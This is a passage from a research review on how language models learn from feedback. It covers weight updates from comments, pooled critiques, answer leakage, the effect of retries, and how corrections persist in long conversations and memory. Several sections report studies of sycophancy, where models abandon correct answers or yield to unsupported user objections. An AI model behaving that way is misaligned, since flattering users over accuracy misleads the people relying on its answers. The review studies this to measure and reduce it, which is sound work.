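Hübotter and colleagues also compared storing feedback in the prompt with storing it in the weights. They selected nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B could almost never solve and allowed 2,750 attempts at each. One version kept the feedback in the prompt, another used SDPO to update the weights after every 16 attempts, and a third sampled new answers without feedback.

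SDPO found a solution in 53.2 percent of runs, compared with 41.5 percent for plain sampling without feedback and 35.6 percent for keeping a long history of feedback in the prompt. On one problem, only SDPO succeeded, after 321 attempts. The teacher's first answers to these problems were almost always wrong, so the feedback helped even when it was not enough for the model to write a correct solution.

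The experiment used nine problems, and the lead over plain sampling is about one problem. It also tests only repair, because the model trains on the problem it is trying to solve. Still, it suggests that weight updates can help a model use more feedback than its prompt can hold.

### Feedback pooled over several attempts

When every attempt at a problem fails, the failures may contain different useful ideas. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a method called GOLF. A judge model criticises each attempt, and the program puts all the failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt. The model then writes a new group of answers.

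If the original group did badly, the program replaces one of its failed answers with a successful new one. Eight failed answers would all get the same reward, so RL would have nothing to learn from. With one success, the average reward is 0.125, and subtracting it leaves +0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure. The model then learns to give the successful answer without the critiques in its prompt.

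Huang and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 requests from real chats and tested them on separate sets of conversation and writing tasks. For all three trained versions in the table, the reward came from comparing each answer with a reference answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| Rewards only | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Rewards and critiques of single attempts | 40.92 | 66.96 |
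| GOLF | 50.19 | 69.26 |

Critiques of single attempts added almost nothing to the reward, but pooling them helped. With Llama, more than two fifths of GOLF's lead over training with rewards alone comes from one score, the length-controlled version of the chat test AlpacaEval. The lead on that test looks much smaller in Huang and colleagues' description of the learning curves, so the gain of about two points with Qwen is the safer estimate.

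They also report that GOLF needed about 2.2 times fewer training steps than RL with rewards alone. But each step involves a second group of answers and a longer prompt, so the saving in computation is smaller. In this method, only successful rewrites affect the model's ordinary answers, and the reasons in the critiques affect the weights by helping the model find those rewrites.

### Critics that train alongside the agent

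A critic can become less useful as the agent improves. Early on, an agent may need a reminder to search before buying something, but later it may fail because it overlooks one detail. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ECHO, a method that trains both models together. After the agent's first attempt, the critic writes several critiques, the agent tries again with each one, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

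The critic's reward depends on how much the agent improves. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁, the reward is

ln((1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)),

where η is a small positive number that keeps the formula finite at a perfect score. With η = 0.05, an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic about 0.05, and one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.41. The formula makes it worthwhile for the critic to find the last small faults in a nearly perfect attempt. If a critique makes the agent worse, the reward is negative.

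Li, Jiang and colleagues compared ECHO with GRPO under the same training budget. With Qwen3-4B, the average score over four environments was 70.57 for GRPO and 77.85 for ECHO. The largest gain, from 33.25 to 47.25, was in DeepSearch, where answering a question takes several searches. The gains were smaller in ALFWorld (87.50 to 91.25) and ScienceWorld (79.14 to 82.88). With Qwen2.5 7B, the average rose from 74.14 to 79.03.

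Training with a reward alone did worse, but ECHO changes several things at once. It adds a second model, the agent practises revising its attempts, and the agent has the critique in its prompt when RL updates it on the revised attempts. In this last respect ECHO is closer to RL2F than to self-distillation, which trains the model to behave as if it had seen the comment when it hasn't. Training and testing took place in the same environments, so the scores don't show whether the skill would carry over to others.

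### Different updates for different user comments

People's messages are harder to learn from than test results because they can mix corrections with preferences and new requests. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies self-distillation to whole messages. In one example, a user asks for "YES or NO" and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Seeing this objection makes the model less likely to continue after "YES", and training teaches it to make the same change without seeing the objection.

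They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations between people and older OpenAI models. Nobody labelled the messages as feedback. The model improved on all five reported benchmark scores. It rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but a score for mathematics and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. These before-and-after comparisons show that ordinary conversations contain usable information, but they don't show that training on a score extracted from the same messages would have worked less well.

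Li and colleagues argue that a model should not learn everything in a message in the same way. Their method, SLIFT, splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original request. A part is a Fix if every valid answer must satisfy it, a Spec if only some valid answers do, and a Null if it is unrelated, unclear or contradictory. In their example, a factual correction is a Fix, a request for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and a request for a poem is a Null.

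With Qwen3-8B, Fixes made up only 23.6 percent of the parts in simulated feedback and 19.4 percent in feedback from real users. More than a third of the parts in real users' feedback were Nulls.

SLIFT stores the two useful kinds of feedback in separate LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged. The first adapter, the Generalist, learns from Fixes through self-distillation, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original predictions. The second, the Specialist, learns from Specs. It takes each new request and the Generalist's answer as input, and either keeps the answer or describes a change for the Generalist to make.

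The next table shows average scores on new requests from MemoryBench, a test of learning from past feedback. Another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, played the user.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.17 | 49.81 |
| Best retrieval of past conversations | 48.95 | 49.56 |
| Best system of stored notes | 47.46 | 48.10 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 47.81 | 48.41 |
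| Fine-tuning on the better answers | 48.63 | 49.26 |
| Self-distillation from whole messages | 49.56 | 48.69 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.88 | 51.42 |
| SLIFT | 55.85 | 53.22 |

Moving feedback into the weights did not always improve performance. Three of the training methods did about as well as an unadapted model or worse, and only SLIFT clearly improved both models. When Li and colleagues sent Fixes and Specs through the same adapter, the Ministral average fell from 53.22 to 51.05. A signal that preserved only which of two answers was better did not help, which partly addresses the objection that a simpler signal would have been enough.

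The gains were smaller with feedback from real users. With Ministral, SLIFT added 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. On new requests from the same source as the training conversations, it improved the win rate against the original answers by about one point. A model rated 97.0 percent of the simulated first comments fully usable, but only 50.4 percent of the real ones, which probably explains part of the difference.

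Training SLIFT takes more resources than ordinary self-distillation but fewer than the two methods that need complete better answers. SLIFT also adds a step to every reply, although the Specialist changed fewer than a fifth of the answers in each test. When the Specialist's training data contained no examples of answers that should be left alone, the IFEval score fell from 69.71 to 57.63.

### Turning a comment directly into weight changes

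The methods described so far need a training run to learn from new comments. Wen and colleagues avoid this with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. Their method, vSFT, trains the hypernetwork in advance so that it can later turn a comment into an adapter for the agent without further gradient calculations.

The adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W + αBA,

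where α is a constant and A and B are two thin matrices. A full update to a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 would require a million numbers. With a rank of 8, as in vSFT, A and B together contain only 16,000.

An agent gets up to ten attempts at a task. After each failure, a supervisor, which can be a copy of the agent, diagnoses the mistake and writes a reflection on it and a reusable skill. The hypernetwork turns these comments, along with the general instructions and examples, into a new adapter for the next attempt, so the agent itself sees only the task and its current actions.

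To train the hypernetwork, Wen and colleagues first ran agents with the comments in their prompts, as in Reflexion, and kept the attempts that succeeded. They then removed the comments from the agent's prompt and gave them to the hypernetwork, which learned to produce adapters that made the agent repeat the successful actions.

The next table shows success rates in percent for Qwen3-4B. The ALFWorld column averages the results from familiar and unfamiliar houses. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that meets a description. GiGPO is another form of RL.

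| Method | Attempts per task | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| GiGPO | 1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Reflexion | Up to 10 | 78.8 | 30.8 |
| vSFT, first attempt only | 1 | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| vSFT | Up to 10 | 92.7 | 49.0 |

The comparison with Reflexion is good evidence for using weights, since both methods allow ten attempts. Training on successful ALFWorld attempts doesn't explain the whole difference, because an agent that combined ordinary fine-tuning with Reflexion reached only 83.1 percent there. Wen and colleagues also gave the agent the same reflections, either in its prompt or through the adapter, on tasks that both methods had failed at first, and the agent solved more of these tasks with the adapter.

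The comparison with RL is skewed towards vSFT because the RL agents had only one attempt. On its first attempt, vSFT did much worse than GRPO. In a fairer test, Wen and colleagues gave a GiGPO-trained agent nine attempts per task and limited the methods with feedback to two trials. The agent solved 86.1 percent of the ALFWorld tasks alone, 86.5 percent with Reflexion and 88.7 percent with vSFT. Most of the large lead over RL therefore seems to come from extra attempts. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of language feedback, because the RL agents also differ from vSFT in their training.

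The method takes less data and time to train than the standard GRPO setup. On ALFWorld, data collection took 10,712 attempts instead of 284,160, and total training time fell from 623 hours to 54. A run on the familiar houses took about as long with vSFT (608 seconds) as with Reflexion (592). A better supervisor can also help. With Qwen-Plus writing the comments, the WebShop result rose from 49.0 to 59.8 percent when Wen and colleagues also trained the hypernetwork on its comments.

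Basic vSFT doesn't produce a lasting change. Each new adapter replaces the previous one, and the comments remain stored as text for the hypernetwork to read again. To test whether the changes could last, Wen and colleagues merged the adapters from many solved tasks into one and gave it to the agent for a different set of tasks. The agent did substantially better than one making its first attempt with ordinary vSFT. A written summary of the same kind of feedback, kept in the prompt for every task, barely helped.

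## Whether the content of the feedback does the work

Most of the evidence that models learn from comments is that their second answers are better than their first. But a model that corrects a wrong answer after reading a comment may have succeeded only because it had another try.

### What retries achieve alone

Suppose a solver has a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. It will succeed within five tries about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) without learning anything.

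First-try accuracy alone doesn't determine how much retrying helps. The 30 percent might be an average over a set of questions, half of which the solver gets right 60 percent of the time and half of which it never gets right. Five tries would then solve nearly all of the easier half and none of the other, or about half of the set. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of retrying, by giving the same solver the same number of tries under three conditions:

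- with the full comment
- with only a statement that the answer was wrong
- with no comment

The effect of the comment's content is the difference in results between giving the full comment and saying only "wrong". Comparing the bare "wrong" with no comment measures the effect of the verdict alone.

The no-comment condition is easy to get wrong. In most of these experiments, a program checks each answer and ends the conversation once the answer is right, so even a neutral request to try again reveals that the previous answer was wrong. In a true no-comment condition, the program asks for another answer whether the previous one was right or wrong, and grades the final answer.

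### Stopping at the right answer

Early claims that models could correct their own reasoning had this problem. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined methods in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. Earlier researchers had used the answer key to stop the revisions as soon as the answer was correct. Huang, Chen and colleagues allowed up to two rounds of self-criticism, first with the key and then without it. Without the key, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life).

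| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key limited revision to wrong answers and gave the model more tries at them. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so picking at random among the options not yet rejected would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to about 88 percent in two rounds, close to the 89.7 percent the model reached by criticising itself.

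Generating extra answers also explained the success of a method in which copies of a model debate each other. With nine answers per question, debate scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K, while a majority vote over separate answers scored 88.2 percent.

In a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the model's score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the gain came from the request for a revision, which described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the missing details into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

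These models date from 2023, and newer ones often check their work as they reason, so they may not show the same losses. The answer key still has the same effect in any experiment that stops at the first right answer.

### Comments compared with bare retries

Cupiał and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of this kind alongside their tests of 13 models as students and teachers. In the retry condition, the student saw its last attempt and a request to correct it. The conversation ended after a right answer, so the student could infer from this request only that its attempt was wrong. The other two conditions added a comment, either from a copy of the student or from the teacher that worked best for it. The table shows the average improvement over ten attempts, in percentage points.

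| Task | Retries only | Its own comments | Best teacher's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retries alone produced 43 to 56 percent of the improvement achieved with the best teacher. The teacher's comments added another 10 to 17 points, so their content mattered. A model's comments on its own work added much less. Those gains were largest on Codeforces and ARC-AGI, where the copy of the model that wrote the comments saw test results or a description of the mismatch that the retrying student didn't see.

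The best-teacher figures are somewhat too high, because Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results, which favours lucky teachers. In the ARC-AGI row, Gemma 4 31B also solved 10.5 percent of the puzzles on its first attempt in the retry condition but 53.3 percent when it was its own teacher. No comment could have affected the first attempt, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

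The averages also combine very different results from individual students. On Omni-MATH, the best teacher's comments improved Llama 3.1 8B by 25.6 points more than retries did. For GPT-OSS-120B the advantage was only 0.7 points, and the model's own comments helped it less than half as much as retrying did.

The content of feedback has a clearer effect in some narrower tasks. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) is about translating ordinary sentences into signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that involve time. Comments that identified the faulty part of a translation led to accuracy 9.6 to 26.5 points higher than a generic instruction to try again. The two smallest and two largest gaps all came from the same refinement procedure, with only the text of the comment changed.

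Accurate content can also make answers worse. In *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered questions about a formal database of facts and rules, and often replied "unknown" when the rules proved a statement false. Three rounds of "your answer is wrong, try again" raised the share of correct answers from 43.9 to 81.7 percent. Comments that gave a logic program's verdict raised it to 97.8 percent, though a verdict may come close to stating the answer. When the comment also included a reminder that a missing fact is not necessarily false, accuracy was 14.4 points lower than with bare retries. The reminder was correct, but GPT-5.4 seems to have applied it too widely and answered "unknown" even more often.

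### Four levels of user feedback

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tested two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B. Each model revised each answer only once, so retries cannot explain the results.

To create the synthetic cases, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had a model insert one error into a good answer. The model might reverse a cause and its effect, swap a name, invert a condition or remove an essential detail. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses the words that limit it to those accounts, so it deletes every user. The same model then wrote three short comments in the style of a hurried user. One gave the correction, one pointed out the problem, and one only said the answer was wrong.

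| Model | No comment | Only "wrong" | What is wrong | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

Qwen3-8B resolved 42.7 percent of synthetic flaws without a comment and 77.9 percent with one, according to the paper's text. The paper's tables list 49.2 and 80.8 percent instead, but the improvement is large either way.

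Being told only "wrong" produced about a third of the total improvement in both models, and the content of the feedback produced the rest. For Qwen3-8B, most of the content's contribution came when the feedback went from naming the problem to giving the correction. A comment that gives the correction contains the answer, so the revision is weak evidence of whether the model could have used a diagnosis.

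The figures for the naturalistic cases, such as the larger model's rise from 70 to 89 percent, are less reliable. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision addressed the comment. Its verdicts agreed well with human verdicts on the synthetic cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the naturalistic ones (0.24). Nobody knew independently what the right correction was in the naturalistic cases, so a revision that followed a mistaken comment could count as a success.

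Don-Yehiya and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies found user feedback useless. Those studies asked a judge model which of two revisions was better overall. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the flaw only when given a comment. The judge preferred the fixed version in only 54.6 percent of the synthetic cases and 34.0 percent of the naturalistic ones. Revisions written without a comment contained more stylistic changes, which apparently affected the judge's choice more than the missing correction did.

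### Whether the teacher gave away the answer

A teacher that knows the solution can raise a student's score by revealing it. Researchers usually tell the teacher not to do this and then check its comments in one of three ways.

The simplest way to deal with leaked answers is the masking filter that Jiang and colleagues used, which searches the feedback for the answer and removes it. String matching does the same search but only counts the leaks. Both miss an answer given in other words, such as "half" for 1/2. A third method is to give a judge model the problem, the solution and the comment, and ask whether the comment reveals the solution. A judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it has to decide how strong a hint can be before it counts as a leak.

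Klissarov and colleagues used two checks, string matching and a judge, which flagged 0.3 percent of cases. Cupiał and colleagues used a judge on Omni-MATH and Linguini and found leaks in at most 5 percent of comments. Teachers that had the answer or the solution leaked more often than teachers that had neither.

These rates are per comment, but one leak spoils a whole conversation. If 5 percent of comments leak independently, a student that receives nine comments has a 37 percent chance of seeing the answer at least once (1 − 0.95⁹). At 0.3 percent, the chance is under 3 percent. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain the results of Klissarov and colleagues. They are a bigger concern on Linguini, where giving Gemma 4 teachers the answer raised their students' accuracy after ten attempts from 19.5 to 46.3 percent. Much of that gain could be genuine, since few teachers could solve these puzzles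 unaided, but leaks could account for a good part of it.

A comment can also solve the hard part of a problem for the student without stating the final answer. In an ARC-AGI puzzle that Cupiał and colleagues publish in full, the student had to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, told the student that the output contained four copies of the shape and how each one was rotated. The student then produced the right grid. Finding the rule is the main difficulty of such a puzzle, and the student only had to apply it. Checking the comment for the final grid would not have detected this help. In LLF-Bench's terms, the comment was closer to a suggestion of what to do next than to an explanation of a mistake.

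### How accurate model-written comments are

In all these experiments, the comments were mostly right. A teacher without privileged information makes more mistakes. Li and Zhong (2025) measured such mistakes in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* by comparing models' feedback with an optimal agent's. The table shows how often DeepSeek R1, the strongest of their four text models, was right when it had to choose the better of two actions, name a best action, or judge whether a given action was optimal.

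| Task | Choosing between two | Naming the best | Judging one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key (a small grid world) | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| HierarchyCraft (gathering and crafting) | 89 | 78 | 91 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| Robomimic (lifting with a robot arm) | 56 | 0 | 46 |

In ALFWorld, about a quarter of R1's judgments were wrong, so a household task with ten actions would get two or three mistaken comments. On the robot arm, R1 did about as well as chance when it had two choices, and it never named the right movement. Smaller models did worse, and their errors were systematic. They tended to judge actions as bad and, when comparing two, to prefer the first one listed.

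Worked examples in the prompt raised R1's accuracy at naming ALFWorld actions from 83 to 93 percent, and newer models would probably do better. But the results support LLF-Bench's use of privileged information to calculate comments, particularly for robot control. They also mean that an agent taught by a model needs some ability to reject a comment.

### Unjustified pushback

Researchers who give feedback only on wrong answers cannot tell whether a model would reject false feedback. A model that changes its answer whenever somebody objects would do well in such experiments. To test for sycophancy, researchers have to challenge right answers too.

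In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows results for three of the models in percent, and the change in accuracy in percentage points. ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI.

| Model and test | Longest reply (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
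|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

With enough room to reason, the Qwen models corrected 43 percent of their wrong answers after a challenge that contained no information about the question. Switching every wrong answer to a random other option would have corrected 33 percent.

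But the model gave its first answer as a single letter, without any reasoning, and could write up to 1,024 tokens before giving its second. Lee did not test a neutral request to think the question over, which might have worked just as well. So the gain is not evidence that models benefit from being doubted.

Lee also gives a rule for when pushback helps on balance. Let a be the model's first-answer accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons. The change in accuracy is

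(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only if a is less than c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is 76 percent, and the model started at 66 percent. If c and k stay the same, indiscriminate pushback becomes harmful once a model is good enough at the task, because it then has more right answers to lose.

Other experiments found a much worse balance between wrong answers corrected and right answers lost. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model that was told it was wrong abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its right answers, depending on its stage of training, and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. By Lee's rule, the final version could benefit only if its initial accuracy were below about 17 percent. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly found that challenges with no content turned right answers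 into wrong ones without correcting wrong answers.

Reasoning models can be more robust. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) describes a test in which every comment gave the same verdict, regardless of the model's answer. GPT-5 mini lost 2.5 and 0.6 percent in the two reported comparisons, while the older o4-mini lost 12.8 and 4.6 percent.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models with a better control. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and kept everything else identical, including the request to answer again, so any difference must come from the objection. Six of the models also did arithmetic problems that required following two counters through a short program, which let Huang and Zhang tell whether a changed answer was a correction or a mistake.

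Two Anthropic models reacted in opposite ways. When a user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, a difference of 51.1 percentage points. It did so by recalculating. Only 15 percent of its replies showed numerical work without an objection, but 70 to 91 percent did under four of the six polite objections, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. In one conversation, it had correctly traced 54 rounds of the program, but after the objection it said it was recalculating, showed no work, and gave a wrong value.

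Sonnet responded to the objection by checking, and based its answer on the result. Counting only changed answers would have treated the two models' behaviour as the same fault.

The form of the objection also matters. Huang and Zhang tested models on questions of moral judgment, measuring whether their verdicts changed but not whether they were correct. A fairly confident opposing opinion shifted GPT-5 mini's answers by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge that named no alternative shifted them by only 4.7. For Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the stronger effect, so a model that resists one kind of pushback may give way to another.

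### Whether training for receptiveness makes this worse

Klissarov and colleagues did not test whether RL2F encourages sycophancy, but there is good reason to worry that it does. A student that receives comments only after wrong answers never has to defend a right one, so training does not penalise it for treating every comment as proof of a mistake.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They measured two behaviours separately. Yielding means dropping a right answer because the user suggests a wrong one without evidence. Updating means correcting a wrong answer after reading a relevant passage, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. They presented the passage either as a reference note or as the user's own claim ("I think ..."). The table gives averages over four sets of questions, in percent.

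| Model | Yielding | Updating from a reference note | Updating from a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The two Llama models gave up right answers after an unsupported suggestion more readily than they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. All four models also made less use of the same passage when it came from the user, so their response did not depend on content alone.

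Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of better and worse replies, separately for each set of questions. Training on examples of justified updating increased such updating in 13 of 16 cases, but in 7 of those 13 it also increased yielding. For example, Llama 3.1 8B updated 15.0 points more often on a set of numerical problems but also yielded 11.7 points more often. Training against yielding also reduced updating. On a fact-checking task, it reduced the same model's yielding by 32.9 points and its updating by about 50. Training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 cases.

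These were small models, and the method was not RL2F, which also rewards students for reasoning their way to an answer. The results show that training for receptiveness can increase sycophancy, but not that it has to. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found a similar trade-off among six methods meant to stop models from following a mistaken majority. Models resisted the majority best on questions where they could check the answer themselves.

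Lee's experiments suggest that reasoning can separate correcting wrong answers from abandoning right ones. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, adjusting its internal activity stopped it from abandoning right answers, but also cut its corrections of wrong ones from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. When models could give only short replies, a signal that predicted which wrong answers they would correct also helped predict which right answers they would abandon. With long replies, the signal no longer helped predict which right answers they would abandon.

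RL2F could be adapted to reward the student for telling justified objections from unjustified ones. The teacher would sometimes object to a right answer, and the student would then earn its reward only by keeping that answer. Testing the trained model on both kinds of objection would show whether it had learned to judge them or only to give way.

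## Whether a correction lasts and stays where it belongs

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a site report, gets the lengths in feet, and replies, "Use metric units in reports for this client." Most models will convert the figures. But the engineer also wants next month's report for this client in metres, reports for an American client in feet, and a way to drop the rule if the first client changes its mind.

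The correction can carry over to next month's report as text, either in the same long conversation or in a saved note. It can also carry over through training that changes the model's weights. These methods differ in how long the correction lasts, how far it spreads, how much it costs and how easily the engineer can undo it.

### Corrections in a long conversation

If the engineer continues the same conversation, the correction stays in the prompt, but the model may stop following it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models combine requirements that arrive at different times. Cook and colleagues later used its benchmark, Lost-in-Conversation, which reveals 600 instructions piece by piece.

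In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which would take 3 hours. The user later adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to change the answer to 5 hours. The late information works much like a correction.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten simulated conversations per instruction. On average, the models scored 39 percent lower when an instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95 percent of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models also had several chances to answer, because a conversation ended as soon as one answer was right.

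Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best results (the 90th percentile of the ten scores) fell by 16 percent, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The engineer might therefore get metres in one conversation and feet in another that began the same way.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance suffered even when the user spread the instruction over just two messages. Laban and colleagues found that models that answer too early guess the missing details and then rely on those guesses. Models also give more weight to the first and last messages than to those in the middle, where a correction ends up as the conversation grows.

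Repeating the requirements helps, but only partly. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

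The final restatement recovered about half of the loss. It also gave the model an extra attempt, which may explain some of the improvement.

When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. The researchers suggest asking the model to summarise all requests and starting a new conversation from the summary. For the engineer, this works only if the summary includes the metric rule and the client it applies to.

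Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models. When the instructions arrived in pieces instead of all at once, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (the small open model Qwen3-14B). Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the problem, which the experiments on resistance to correction left open. They replaced every earlier reply in 2,973 conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose a lot on writing commands for other software but fell on programming, probably because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

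On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement fixed 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, since the same model can give different answers when it repeats a conversation. But old replies clearly matter in some tasks, so a few earlier reports in feet could lead the model to use feet again in the next one, though deleting all the old replies would be a crude remedy.

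*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models fail in these tests because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack ability. It presents a method that significantly reduces the loss.

Tests with other kinds of conversation give mixed results. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though follow-up questions may be harder. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants can still use evidence from earlier in their history as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5 was nearly stable, succeeding on 76 of 100 questions in all three states, while the open models generally declined more. It may be easier for a model to find an old fact when asked for it than to keep following an old rule that nobody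 mentions.

### Notes that carry feedback into later conversations

A saved note keeps the rule after the conversation ends. When the engineer asks for the next report, the program has to find the note and the model has to apply the rule.

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback on one set of tasks improves later performance on different tasks. It combined 11 existing datasets of everyday, legal and academic tasks and used four fifths of the examples for practice. A simulated user commented on the practice answers, and the system then worked on the remaining examples without further comments.

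One study compared three memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, with simple retrieval, which stores past conversations and searches them by keyword or by similarity of meaning. All of them used Qwen3-8B to write the answers. Memory of some kind usually helped, but none of the three systems consistently beat simple retrieval. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model did best with no memory at all.

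Ai and colleagues attribute these results to the difference between declarative memory, which holds facts such as the client's address, and procedural memory, which holds ways of doing a task, such as "use metric units". Systems such as Mem0 and MemoryOS store feedback as if it were another fact. The memory systems were better than keyword search at answering questions about long earlier conversations, which they were designed to do. Performance also rose and fell sharply as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks.

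Li and colleagues, who developed SLIFT, got worse results when they used MemoryBench with a different simulated user. On average, Qwen3-8B scored lower with each of the four memory systems they tried than with no memory. On tasks with long inputs and outputs, MemoryOS lowered the model's score from 46.7 to 31.2.

One problem is that the search may not find the note. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question over several messages changes which documents a search returns, even when the meaning stays the same. If the engineer writes "same again for October" without naming the client or the units, a search based on that message could easily miss the note.

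The note can also change, because some agents repeatedly rewrite their memory to keep it short. *KEEPER* (2026) follows two mistakes through several rewrites. The memory placed the agent in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen, and described an empty pot as containing an unknown substance. The next rewrite corrected the room but not the pot, despite repeated observations that it was empty. Later the agent got the room wrong again. This is only one example, but it shows how a rewrite could lose the words "for this client" or bring back feet after a successful correction.

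### Corrections in the weights over time

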